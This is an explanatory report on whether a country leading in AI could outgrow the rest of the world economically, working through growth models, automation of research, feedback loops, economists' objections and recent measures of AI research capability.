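# Could one country use AI-driven growth to dominate the world economy?

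## What does it mean for one country to outgrow the world?

A country outgrows the world when its economy grows so much faster than everyone else's that it produces more than half of the world's goods and services, and eventually nearly all of them. No country has come near that second stage. People discuss it now because of artificial intelligence. If machines could do most work, and one country had them well before the others, that country might grow at unprecedented rates while its rivals continued to grow at 2 or 3 percent a year. Without a war, it could gain economic hegemony, meaning a share of world output and purchasing power so large that all other countries combined could not match it.

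The idea descends from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human intelligence. Bostrom asked whether the frontrunner in building one would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious route to that position is military. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought (an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI), considers another in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could get there by growth alone, without aggression or breaching international norms. He concludes that the leader, which he takes to be the United States or China, probably could, but only through a concerted effort to stop its techniques from spreading. He describes his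 conclusions as "lightly held" and spends most of the essay on objections to his own opening argument.

Producing 99 percent of world output would not automatically let a country dominate the world. Under the definition in the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, that depends on the situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than the power to destroy. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons but makes well under a thousandth of world output. Davidson deliberately leaves all this out, including whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling away. Without the military questions, what remains is whether growth alone could produce such a share, which economics has some hope of answering.

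### Who makes how much today

Economists usually measure a country's output by its gross domestic product, or GDP. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* defines this as the value added by all producers resident in the country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Value added is what a firm sells minus what it bought from other firms, so the steel in a car counts only once. Because GDP covers resident producers, output counts toward the country where production takes place. A robot factory near Munich with an American owner adds to German GDP, even if the profits go to California.

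A country's share of world output is its GDP divided by world GDP. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world GDP to be about $128 trillion in 2026, including $32.6 trillion from the United States and $21.5 trillion from China, according to Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). That gives the United States a little over 25 percent and China a little under 17 percent.

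Those figures convert each currency into dollars at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity instead values output everywhere at common prices, so a haircut in Chengdu counts for as much as the same haircut in Chicago. Measured this way, China moves ahead of the United States. Its share of world output in 2025 was 19.6 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the United States, 11.4 percent for the euro area and 8.2 percent for India, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

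The choice of exchange rate also affects one of Davidson's fallback positions. He points out that a trading bloc (a group of countries that trade freely with one another and can restrict trade with outsiders) might outgrow the world where a single country could not, and that the United States and its allies already make more than half of world output. This looks right at market exchange rates, where the 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced, a rough stand-in for that alliance, make about 58 percent. At purchasing power parity, the same group makes 39.4 percent. Market rates are the more natural choice for measuring what a country can buy from abroad, which is closer to what hegemony means, so the usual "quarter of the world" for the United States is a fair starting point, though it depends on using market rates.

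### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Growth is exponential when output rises by the same percentage every year, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. Forethought puts the doubling time in recent history at roughly 30 years. If every country grows exponentially at the same rate, each country's share of the world economy stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at 2.3 percent a year for a century, it will still be about eight times as large.

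Growth is superexponential when the yearly rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson draws his charts with a simple equation of this kind:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. If the first takes 30 years, the second takes 15 and the third seven and a half. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite after 60 years. That is impossible in a real economy, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration before some limit sets in. During that period, shares of world output change even when every country follows the same equation, because larger economies grow faster. Davidson argues that a modest head start could grow into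 almost all of world output in this way.

The historical record is ambiguous about whether this sort of acceleration is plausible. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson 2021), an earlier report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, noted that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while the growth of total world output has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000. The first trend suggests that steady growth will continue, but the second suggests that another acceleration is possible. The report also set the usual threshold for "explosive growth" at more than 30 percent a year for the whole world, a rate that doubles output about every two years and eight months.

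Automation might cause the acceleration. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the mental work people do, at their level or above. Full automation means machines can also do all, or almost all, of the physical work. Davidson uses "AGI" for both together. The distinction matters because a country with AGI but no capable robots has a vast supply of engineers but no extra manual workers. Under full automation, an economy can use its output to make more machine workers, which then produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to drive growth up.

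### The arithmetic of shares

How much faster the leader would have to grow, and for how long, depends on the ratio of its output to everyone else's, not on absolute growth rates. The United States produces about 1 unit of output for every 3 produced elsewhere, the same ratio Forethought uses. To hold half of world output, it would have to triple that ratio to 1 to 1. For 90 percent it would need 9 to 1, which is 27 times its present ratio, and for 99 percent it would need 99 to 1, which is 297 times.

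The time this takes depends on the growth gap, the difference between the leader's yearly growth rate and that of the rest of the world. Suppose the leader grows at 19 percent and the others at 3, a gap of 16 percentage points. (These are continuous rates, which compound at every instant. They make the sums easier: the number of years is the natural logarithm of the required multiple, divided by 0.16.)

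| US share of world output | Ratio of US to rest | Growth needed relative to the rest | Years at a 16-point gap | World output if the rest stands still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (today) | 1 to 3 | none | 0 | same as today |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 times | 7 | 1.5 times today's |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 times | 21 | 7.5 times today's |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 297 times | 36 | 75 times today's |

The last column is there because a country can gain share in this scenario without making anyone else poorer. If the rest of the world's output stayed constant, it would make up 1 percent of the total only once world output reached 75 times its present level. If the others kept growing at 3 percent a year for those 36 years, the multiple would be about 220. The 99 percent version therefore requires an enormous increase in the physical or digital goods the world produces. The 50 percent version requires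 far less, since the leader would reach it by tripling its output while the others stagnated.

The gap in growth rates matters far more than the country's starting size. With the same 16-point gap, China, whose output is about a fifth of the rest of the world's at market exchange rates, would reach half of world output in 10 years, only three more than the United States. Britain, starting at 1 to 29, would take 21. With a 2-point gap, the United States would take 55 years to reach half and 285 to reach 99 percent, and it is hard to believe that any national advantage would last that long. If the leader just reached the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth while the others stayed at 3 percent, both measured here as ordinary yearly rates, the three milestones would come after about 5, 14 and 24 years.

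The gap also has to last. Suppose the United States grows 16 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world for two years, until other countries adopt the same machines and grow just as fast. The American share of the world economy would rise from 25 percent to about 31 percent and stay there, which is a large gain but far from hegemony. The outcome therefore depends largely on lead time, meaning how long followers take to reach the stage the leader has already reached, and on how fast the leader pulls ahead in the meantime. If the leader's output doubled every three months while the others barely grew, two years would allow eight doublings, enough to raise its share to almost 99 percent.

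Davidson bases his guess at what the leader might gain on the Industrial Revolution, when by his figures Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. The United States' share is about a quarter, which can't rise eightfold, so he applies the multiple to the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's. That ratio rises from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a bit over 70 percent of world output. He puts China's ratio at 1:4, which would rise to 8:4, or two thirds of world output. Either share would exceed half, which matters in his argument because in his model a country or bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with the others and still outgrow them.

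The United States is forecast to grow more slowly than the world in 2026, so there is no American lead in growth to extrapolate. The IMF forecasts growth of 2.3 percent for the United States and 3.1 percent for the world (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The claim is about what would happen after a change that has not yet shown up in national growth rates.

### What the claim needs

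One country can outgrow the world in this way only if automation makes growth very fast. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much. If they are right, the growth gap stays at a percentage point or two and the rest of the argument hardly matters.

Then the leader has to get most of that growth, and owning the best AI does not guarantee it. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories on how to build new robots. Those robots would count towards German output, and the German government could tax the firms that make them. He expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere.

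Other countries must also fail to catch up. The main reason they might catch up is diffusion, the spread of techniques from the country that developed them through sale, copying, hiring, publication or theft. Davidson is least sure about this part. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who led the *AI 2027* scenario, is much more confident. In the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argues that even a small nation could do it if it had a sizeable head start and the others did not physically attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Those are large conditions, and the second brings back the military questions that Davidson had set aside.

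Finally, the output has to turn into purchasing power. Suppose a country produces a thousand times as much legal advice, software and film as before, and the price of each falls by a factor of a thousand. Its economy has grown enormously when measured by the services it delivers, but it earns the same amount from selling them and can buy no more copper or foreign farmland than before.

These requirements conflict with one another, so meeting them all is harder than a list suggests. Selling AI services abroad is the quickest way for the leader's firms to earn more, but it also helps foreign producers catch up. Withholding the services protects the lead, but the leader then gives up income and the use of foreign factories that would have run on those services, in the years when it is trying to grow fastest. Prices create a similar tension, because as automation makes a service more abundant,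 each unit of it is likely to buy less of anything else.

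## Can a fully automated economy grow without more people?

In standard growth models, a fully automated economy can grow without more people, provided that machines do every job that goes into making more machines. Output then grows as fast as the country can build machines, whether its population rises or falls. Population matters a great deal today because most production still needs people at some point.

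If a workshop has ten workers and ten lathes, ten more lathes would help a little, since a breakdown would no longer leave anyone idle, but there would be too few workers to run them all. Economists use the term diminishing returns to capital when each additional machine adds less than the one before. Machines also wear out, so a country that keeps adding them to the same workforce eventually spends its whole investment budget on replacements. Rich countries have kept growing because their workers have become more productive, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). A richer country can afford more machines, but its wealth doesn't give it more workers, so labour becomes scarce.

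### Output as a list of tasks

Economists often model automation by treating production as a long list of necessary tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note on what poorer countries would lose by adopting AI late, sets out a simple version. In this version, f is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the productivity of each worker.

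Output is highest when firms spread the machines evenly over the machine tasks, so each of those tasks gets K/f. Workers spread over the remaining tasks in the same way, which gives each of them AL/(1−f). If machines do 40 percent of tasks, the whole machine stock serves that 40 percent and the whole workforce serves the other 60. Total output Y is a weighted geometric average of the two:

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1−f))^(1−f)

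Because the formula multiplies the two parts, machines cannot fully make up for missing people. If even one percent of tasks needs people and there are none, output is zero. The exponent f also determines how quickly returns to new machines diminish, as the table shows for a fixed workforce.

| Share of tasks done by machines | Output after doubling the machines | Output after multiplying them by 1,000 |
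| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.9 times | 500 times |
| 99% | 1.99 times | 930 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 1,000 times |

As f approaches 1, the exponent on the labour part approaches zero, so that part approaches 1 and drops out. Output becomes Y = qK, where K is the stock of machines and q is the yearly output from one unit of machinery. If the country invests a share s of its output, it adds s·q·K machines a year, while a fraction d of the existing ones wears out. The machine stock and output then both grow at the rate s·q − d, which does not depend on the number of workers or their productivity.

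### Where 18 percent a year comes from

The growth rate that people most often attach to this limit comes from Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They assume that a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and that 10 percent of machines wear out. Instead of fixing the investment share, they let households choose it. Households discount the future by 4 percent a year (ρ), and a parameter η, set at 2, measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. The resulting growth rate is

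(q − ρ − d) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

or 18 percent a year, which doubles output about every four years. To sustain it, households invest 56 percent of everything the economy produces. The other formula gives the same answer: 0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18.

No automated economy exists, so none of these numbers comes from measuring one. Latham-Proença uses 18 percent growth as a benchmark and says it is neither an empirical estimate nor his forecast. He has no credible figure for q once the capital stock includes robots, data centres, power systems, mines and everything needed to reproduce them. He calculates that with a 25 percent investment share and 5 percent wear, q would have to be 0.92 to give 18 percent growth.

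Growth depends at least as much on the investment share as on the machines. If a country had the machines Korinek and Suh describe but invested only a quarter of its output, as is ordinary today, it would grow at 0.25 × 0.50 − 0.10, or 2.5 percent a year. Full automation would then barely change its growth rate. The 18 percent growth rate depends on people seeing high returns and choosing to consume less than half of what they produce, or on a government making that choice for them.

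An economy can also grow a lot without automating every task. With Korinek and Suh's figures and a fixed workforce, the formula above implies that if machines did 90 percent of tasks, output could rise roughly 10,000-fold before investment did no more than replace worn-out machines. But the formula optimistically assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks (a measure of how easily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change). Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5, so abundant machine work makes up less well for scarce human work, and output has a ceiling however many machines are added. With their starting values, the ceiling at 90 percent automation is about 23 times initial output.

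A 23-fold increase in output would still raise the US share of world output from a quarter to almost 89 percent if no other country grew. Under the same assumption, machines would have to do at least 97 percent of tasks for the share to reach 99 percent. A country could therefore pass half of world output while people still did a good deal of the work, but the more extreme version of the claim requires something close to full automation.

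### Machines instead of population

China and India have large economies partly because they have so many workers. In a fully automated economy, a country's rank would depend on its stock of machines, including the power plants that run them, and on how much of its output it put into building more. If a small country started with one twentieth of a large country's machines, and both used machines like those in Korinek and Suh's model, the small country could overtake the large one in about 19 years without adding people by investing 56 percent of its output while the large one invested 25 percent.

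Size alone doesn't make an economy grow faster in this model, because the growth rate, s·q − d, is the same for large and small economies. Two countries that automate at the same time and invest at the same rate therefore keep their shares of world output. Larger economies do grow faster in Davidson's charts, but that requires something beyond machines that build machines, such as automated research that keeps improving them. Without that, a country gains share only by automating earlier, investing more or using better machines.

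A country doesn't have to fund the investment from its own savings, since foreigners can pay for the robots. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) allows for this in a simulation that runs to 2100. Capital moves freely between the model's 17 regions, and each region decides every year whether to adopt the most automated technology available to it. The paper runs the model with two United Nations population forecasts. The 2017 forecast put China's population at about 1.03 billion in 2100, and the 2024 one puts it at about 635 million.

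They also vary the speed of automation. In the slow case, capital's share of American income rises from 34 percent in 2017 to 37 percent in 2050, in line with recent decades. In the fast case, which they call transformative AI, it reaches 60 percent.

| UN population forecast | Automation | US share of world output, 2100 | China's share, 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | slow | 11.2% | 25.6% |
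| 2017 | fast | 20.3% | 29.5% |
| 2024 | slow | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | fast | 25.3% | 16.9% |

Fast automation raises the American share in both forecasts, largely because of wages. American firms automate immediately because wages there are high, while China, where wages are lower, waits until 2042 under the 2024 forecast. Meanwhile, investment flows to the early adopters. American output in 2050 is 90 percent higher than with slow automation, but world output is only 2 percent higher, so most of the early American gain is production that would otherwise have taken place elsewhere.

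Benzell and colleagues describe the result as restored American "economic hegemony", but they use the phrase more loosely than this report does. Their highest figure for either country in 2100 is under 30 percent. The American lead also results partly from their calibration, which assumes that the United States stays more productive than China all century.

The simulation also does not test full automation, since workers still earn 40 percent of income in the fast case. Population therefore matters almost as much with fast automation as with slow. Switching from the 2017 to the 2024 population forecast cuts China's output in 2100 by 48 percent with slow automation and by 45 percent with fast. When capital can move freely, it goes where there are workers to use it, so a country with half the workers tends to attract half the machines. This holds in such models as long as production needs any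 labour. Immigration matters for the same reason. With slow automation, ending it after 2025 would reduce the American share in 2100 from 14.4 to 9.2 percent.

Partial automation magnifies differences in productivity. A more productive country gets more out of each machine, which attracts more machines, and the effect grows with capital's share of income. In a simplified version of the model, a country with 1.3 times another's productivity has about 1.5 times its output per worker when capital earns a third of income, and nearly twice when capital earns 60 percent.

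In the full simulation, with slow automation and the 2024 forecast, foreigners own more than half of the capital in the United States by 2100. The American share of world income is 13.6 percent, slightly below its share of output, while China's is 15.6 percent, slightly above its share of output. A small country with many foreign-owned robots could have a very large GDP but modest purchasing power.

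### Work that people keep

People may keep doing some work because customers or voters want them to. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and oversight of AI systems. They point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after better machines replaced them for most transport.

How much the remaining human work slows growth depends on where in the economy it is. Relying on people for childcare doesn't slow a factory in which robots build robots, but requiring an official to personally approve each new power plant might. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which machines can reproduce without human help but making consumer goods still requires people. The stock of machines grows at full speed, while consumption grows at a fraction of that rate. If capital's exponent in the production function for consumer goods is one third,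 18 percent growth in machines gives 6 percent growth in consumption. If people and machines are harder to substitute for each other than this example assumes, the number and productivity of workers continue to limit consumption.

A government could also reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They simulate a government that restricts automation from year 14 onwards to keep wages growing as fast as possible. At first, output is only slightly lower than it would be without the restrictions, but eventually it is a tiny fraction of what it could have been. That would be a serious handicap against a rival that automated without restriction, but a country might accept it because its wages and output would both still be rising.

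Latham-Proença roughly estimates growth under partial automation. If machines took over 75 percent of the tasks that people still do, growth would reach 12.1 percent a year, and if they took over 50 percent, it would reach 7.7 percent, compared with 18 percent in the full-automation benchmark. He interpolates between today's growth and the benchmark, so these figures are no more reliable than the benchmark. If the rest of the world grew at 3 percent a year, the United States would reach half of world output in about 7 years at 18 percent growth, 12 years at 12.1 percent and 23 years at 7.7 percent.

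Physical work may be a harder limit. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that machines struggle with much of what people find easy. Walking over rough ground takes a great deal of computation, for example, while arithmetic takes a computer a single operation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a growth model with "bottleneck" tasks. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a bit more of it also does. The paper assumes, rather than shows, that physical bottlenecks exist. If computing power is limited, people can stay employed because automating these tasks would take a large but finite amount of it. If computing power grows without limit, the same result requires at least one essential physical task that machines couldn't do with any amount of it, which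 is much harder to believe.

Even a temporary shortage of capable robots would change the course of growth. Korinek and Suh simulate a burst of automation, such as AI taking over mental work, that leaves many harder tasks still to be automated. At first, the economy has too few machines to do all the work they have become capable of. By about year nine it has built enough of them, labour becomes scarce again, and further growth depends on automating the remaining tasks. A leading country could still gain a considerable advantage over others in those nine years.

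Disagreement over these remaining tasks accounts for much of the spread in forecasts. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls them weak links because the slowest part of production limits the whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find in American data that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automating a task therefore grow over time, but slowly.

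Their forecasts range widely. One puts output only 4 percent higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by then, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post whose author expects at least 30 percent. Simulations by RAND, an American research organisation, suggest that widespread use of AI agents would add about 3.8 percentage points to growth between 2025 and 2045. At that pace, the United States would need nearly three decades to reach half of world output, even if no other country benefited.

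### The machines a country starts with

Automation lets machines do more kinds of work, but the country still has to build them. In Korinek and Suh's model, if every task became automatable overnight, output with the existing capital stock would rise by only about 31 percent. Any further increase would require years of investment. Even the 31 percent is optimistic, because it assumes that any machine can switch to any task, and a delivery van, for example, can't be used for accounting. Korinek and Suh also consider the case where each task needs specialised equipment. None of that equipment exists when a task first becomes automatable, so people keep doing the task until someone has built enough.

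Forethought estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A country with 1 percent of that would need about 25 years at 18 percent growth to own as much as everyone else combined, assuming everyone else's capital stayed constant. Davidson guesses that physical capital could double in about a year after AGI. At that rate, the country would need between six and seven years.

Kokotajlo and Davidson debated such a case in the LessWrong comments on Forethought's essay. Kokotajlo imagined Israel reaching superhuman AI six months before the United States. Israel would convert its factories to make robots, and it would pay for minerals by selling software, drugs and films abroad. He conceded that the example fails if Israel has only 5 percent of the world's computing power, since the United States, with more than ten times as much, would soon catch up. Davidson questioned the factory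 expansion. A country expanding that fast would want existing companies' machines and know-how, and those companies could demand a large share of the gains in return. His example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Its plants took many years of its suppliers' output to build, and he thought replacing them would take months even for a country with far better AI.

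## Would growth keep speeding up once research is automated?

Machines that build more machines give an economy a fast but steady growth rate, such as Korinek and Suh's 18 percent a year. Growth keeps speeding up only if the machines also get better, which takes research. Research raises q, the yearly output from each unit of machinery, in the growth formula s·q − d, so every improvement raises the growth rate. The larger output can pay for more research.

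Ideas get harder to find, which works against this loop. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. While people do the research, steady progress requires ever more researchers, and a richer country can't simply buy more people. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, meaning that it comes from research but lasts only as long as the research effort keeps increasing. If AI does the research, money can buy more researchers in the form of chips, and each improvement in AI also makes those researchers better.

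### When each doubling comes sooner

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) combines these two forces into one number, r, which is how many times a technology's performance doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research and r is exactly 1, the AI researchers can do twice as much after each doubling in performance, but the next doubling takes twice as much work, so doublings come at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer, even with AI doing all the research.

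Small differences in r matter a lot. The table assumes that AI does all the research on its own software, using a fixed stock of chips, and that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
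| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

Past research on software does not clearly show which row of the table applies. Forethought cites estimates of r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem solvers. One estimate for AI software as a whole is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A separate review, which allows for the limited computing power available for experiments, puts r between 0.5 and 2. That range covers the whole table, from an explosion within a few years to almost no progress.

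Acceleration also has to end at some point, because r falls as a technology approaches its physical limits, but it can end earlier for other reasons. Forethought's historical example is world population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Larger populations found better ways to grow food, which fed still more people. But the population has grown more slowly since 2000, mostly because people have chosen to have fewer children. An automated economy could slow down similarly if people chose to consume its output instead of reinvesting it.

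### The condition for explosive growth

An economy has many kinds of research, and progress in one helps others. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network of research sectors and calls the effect of these links the technological feedback loop. It also describes an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, which the paper defines as growth whose rate keeps rising, however slowly.

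A simplified network shows what goes into that comparison. Suppose AI does a share f of the research in each sector, while a fixed number of people do the rest. Growth then accelerates if

f₁r₁(a₁ + b₁) + f₂r₂(a₂ + b₂) + … > 1

with one term for each sector. The r in each term has the same meaning as before, so it is smaller in sectors where ideas get harder to find more quickly. The number a is how many times the economy's AI research capacity doubles, as a direct result, when that sector's technology doubles. Software that needs half as many chips to run the same AI researcher has an a of 1. The number b is the further gain that comes through higher output, which buys more chips. The a terms make up the technological loop and the b terms the economic one. If people do all the research, every f is zero and so is the sum, because neither better software nor more money adds any researchers.

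Under this formula, a little automation outside software can make progress speed up instead of slowing down. Suppose AI does all software research and r for software is 0.9. Ignoring the economic loop, the sum is 0.9 and progress slows. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research, where Forethought puts r at about 4, that adds 0.05 × 4, or 0.2. The sum is then 1.1, and progress accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated, their model reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite, so the result is better read as several years of rapidly rising growth.

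The simulation is calibrated to trends in AI progress from a period when the number of researchers, their funding and the supply of chips all grew quickly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress each one caused. The answer depends heavily on that division. In the simplified network, lowering r for software from 0.9 to 0.7 brings the sum down to 0.9, and the explosion disappears even though the amount of automation is the same. The six-year result therefore depends on past returns to research carrying over to AI researchers, which nobody has yet been able to check.

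The simplified formula treats f as a fixed number, but bottlenecks can lower it. If AI work can't easily replace the remaining human work, adding more AI work helps less and less, and the effective value of f shrinks towards zero. The loop continues only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as this happens fast enough. They disagree with more cautious economists largely about whether it would.

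### Software and factories run at different speeds

A developer can copy better software onto every suitable chip in the country within days, but robots, power stations and chip factories have to be built one at a time. A country's AI capability could therefore grow explosively well before its economic output does.

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. It estimates a roughly 50, 65 and 80 percent chance, respectively, that each loop alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress, and about a 90 percent chance that all three together would. These are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation and any human decision to slow down.

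The factory loop has better odds of accelerating growth than the software loop, even though factories seem much harder to speed up, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also find even slightly better designs, r is above 1. Scarce raw materials could pull it back down, although Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. The factory loop is slower to get going than the software loop, which could start soonest and run fastest but is also the most likely to slow down.

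How much slower depends on how quickly machines can reproduce. At Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth rate, physical capital takes almost four years to double, while Davidson guesses it would take about one year just after AGI. To double in one year with the same investment share and depreciation, each dollar of machinery would have to produce about $1.40 of output a year instead of 50 cents. Even if all output were invested and people consumed nothing, it would have to produce 79 cents. Davidson's estimate therefore assumes that machinery becomes much more productive as well as able to work without people.

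This difference affects a country's share of world output more than the speed of software progress does. In the most favourable row of the table above, AI software becomes about 1,000 times better in 3.3 years. If physical capital grew at 18 percent a year over the same period, it would reach 1.8 times its initial size. If American output rose in proportion and the rest of the world stood still, the US share would go from 25 to about 38 percent. If physical capital instead doubled every year, it would grow almost tenfold and the share would reach 77 percent. Better software would also get more out of existing equipment, so output could rise faster than the capital stock, but a plant such as a steelworks can produce only so much, however well it is managed.

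### Reasons to expect much less

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth and judged growth of 30 percent a year "very unlikely". Davidson had argued, in part, that world growth had already risen tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise was at least conceivable. Jones objected that this ratio depends almost entirely on how slow ancient growth was. If it was 0.03 percent, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Measured in percentage points, growth has risen by about 3, nowhere near 30.

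Davidson agreed that the ratio was fragile, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3 percent growth, and would have been wrong. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks history makes explosive growth impossible, but it doesn't make such growth likely, and the case for expecting it has to rest on the feedback loops.

Jones's main worry here was bottlenecks. The amount of computation a dollar could buy had been growing by more than 30 percent a year, yet American productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. The parts of the economy that improve fastest tend to shrink as a share of spending, leaving growth to depend on the parts that improve slowly. This happened much earlier to farming, which fell from about half of the economy to a couple of percent because it became so productive that food got cheap. Jones also gave the example of self-driving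 cars, which save the labour of driving but don't get passengers there any sooner, and putting more of them on the road might make traffic worse.

Research has bottlenecks of its own. Jones pointed out that an AI system that needed a larger particle collider to choose between two theories would have to wait a long time for the result. Clinical trials, crop trials and tests of how quickly a new alloy corrodes involve shorter waits. If experiments take up 10 percent of a project's time and thinking takes up the other 90, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. AI might also choose better experiments or run many at once, but some experiments have a minimum duration. Building causes similar delays, since new factories need sites, permits and grid connections before anyone can install robots.

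Jones also expected political resistance, because growth at 30 percent would make existing equipment and skills obsolete within a few years, and the people who had them would try to block it. Most of the world's people live in countries that have not managed to deploy existing technology. Resistance could raise or lower the leader's share of world output. If it held back the rest of the world more than the leader, the growth gap would be larger, even if world growth never came close to 30 percent.

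Davidson replied that output could rise a long way without rebuilding everything. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million. If AI gave everyone that higher standard of living within 18 years, growth would average about 30 percent a year. His other example, expert services such as medicine, law and teaching, is more convincing because one capable AI system can serve any number of people. By contrast, much of what a millionaire buys is large houses, travel and other people's time, and the first two need a lot of construction.

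In his 2021 review, Jones did not see machine learning as anywhere close to taking over general cognitive work. That view is now dated, because AI systems do a good deal of this work, but his points about experiments, travel and construction do not depend on it.

The same concerns explain why many economic forecasts are so far below Davidson's. The extra 3.8 percentage points of growth a year that RAND forecasts would be remarkable by historical standards, but slow compared with a singularity in six years. Economists can accept that AI will become extremely capable and still expect modest growth for a decade or two, if they think the last of Charles Jones's weak links will take that long to automate. Such a delay would give followers more time to catch up before the leader's growth became explosive.

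### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies are the first place to look for the feedback loop because they have the best systems and the strongest reasons to use them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially and puts the doubling time in METR's original chart at four months.

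Models did much worse on tasks that depended on judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so it could be one of the remaining human tasks that keep f below 1.

The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. How much harder longer tasks are is also unclear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going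 from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling in task length doesn't mean a steady gain in ability, let alone in research output.

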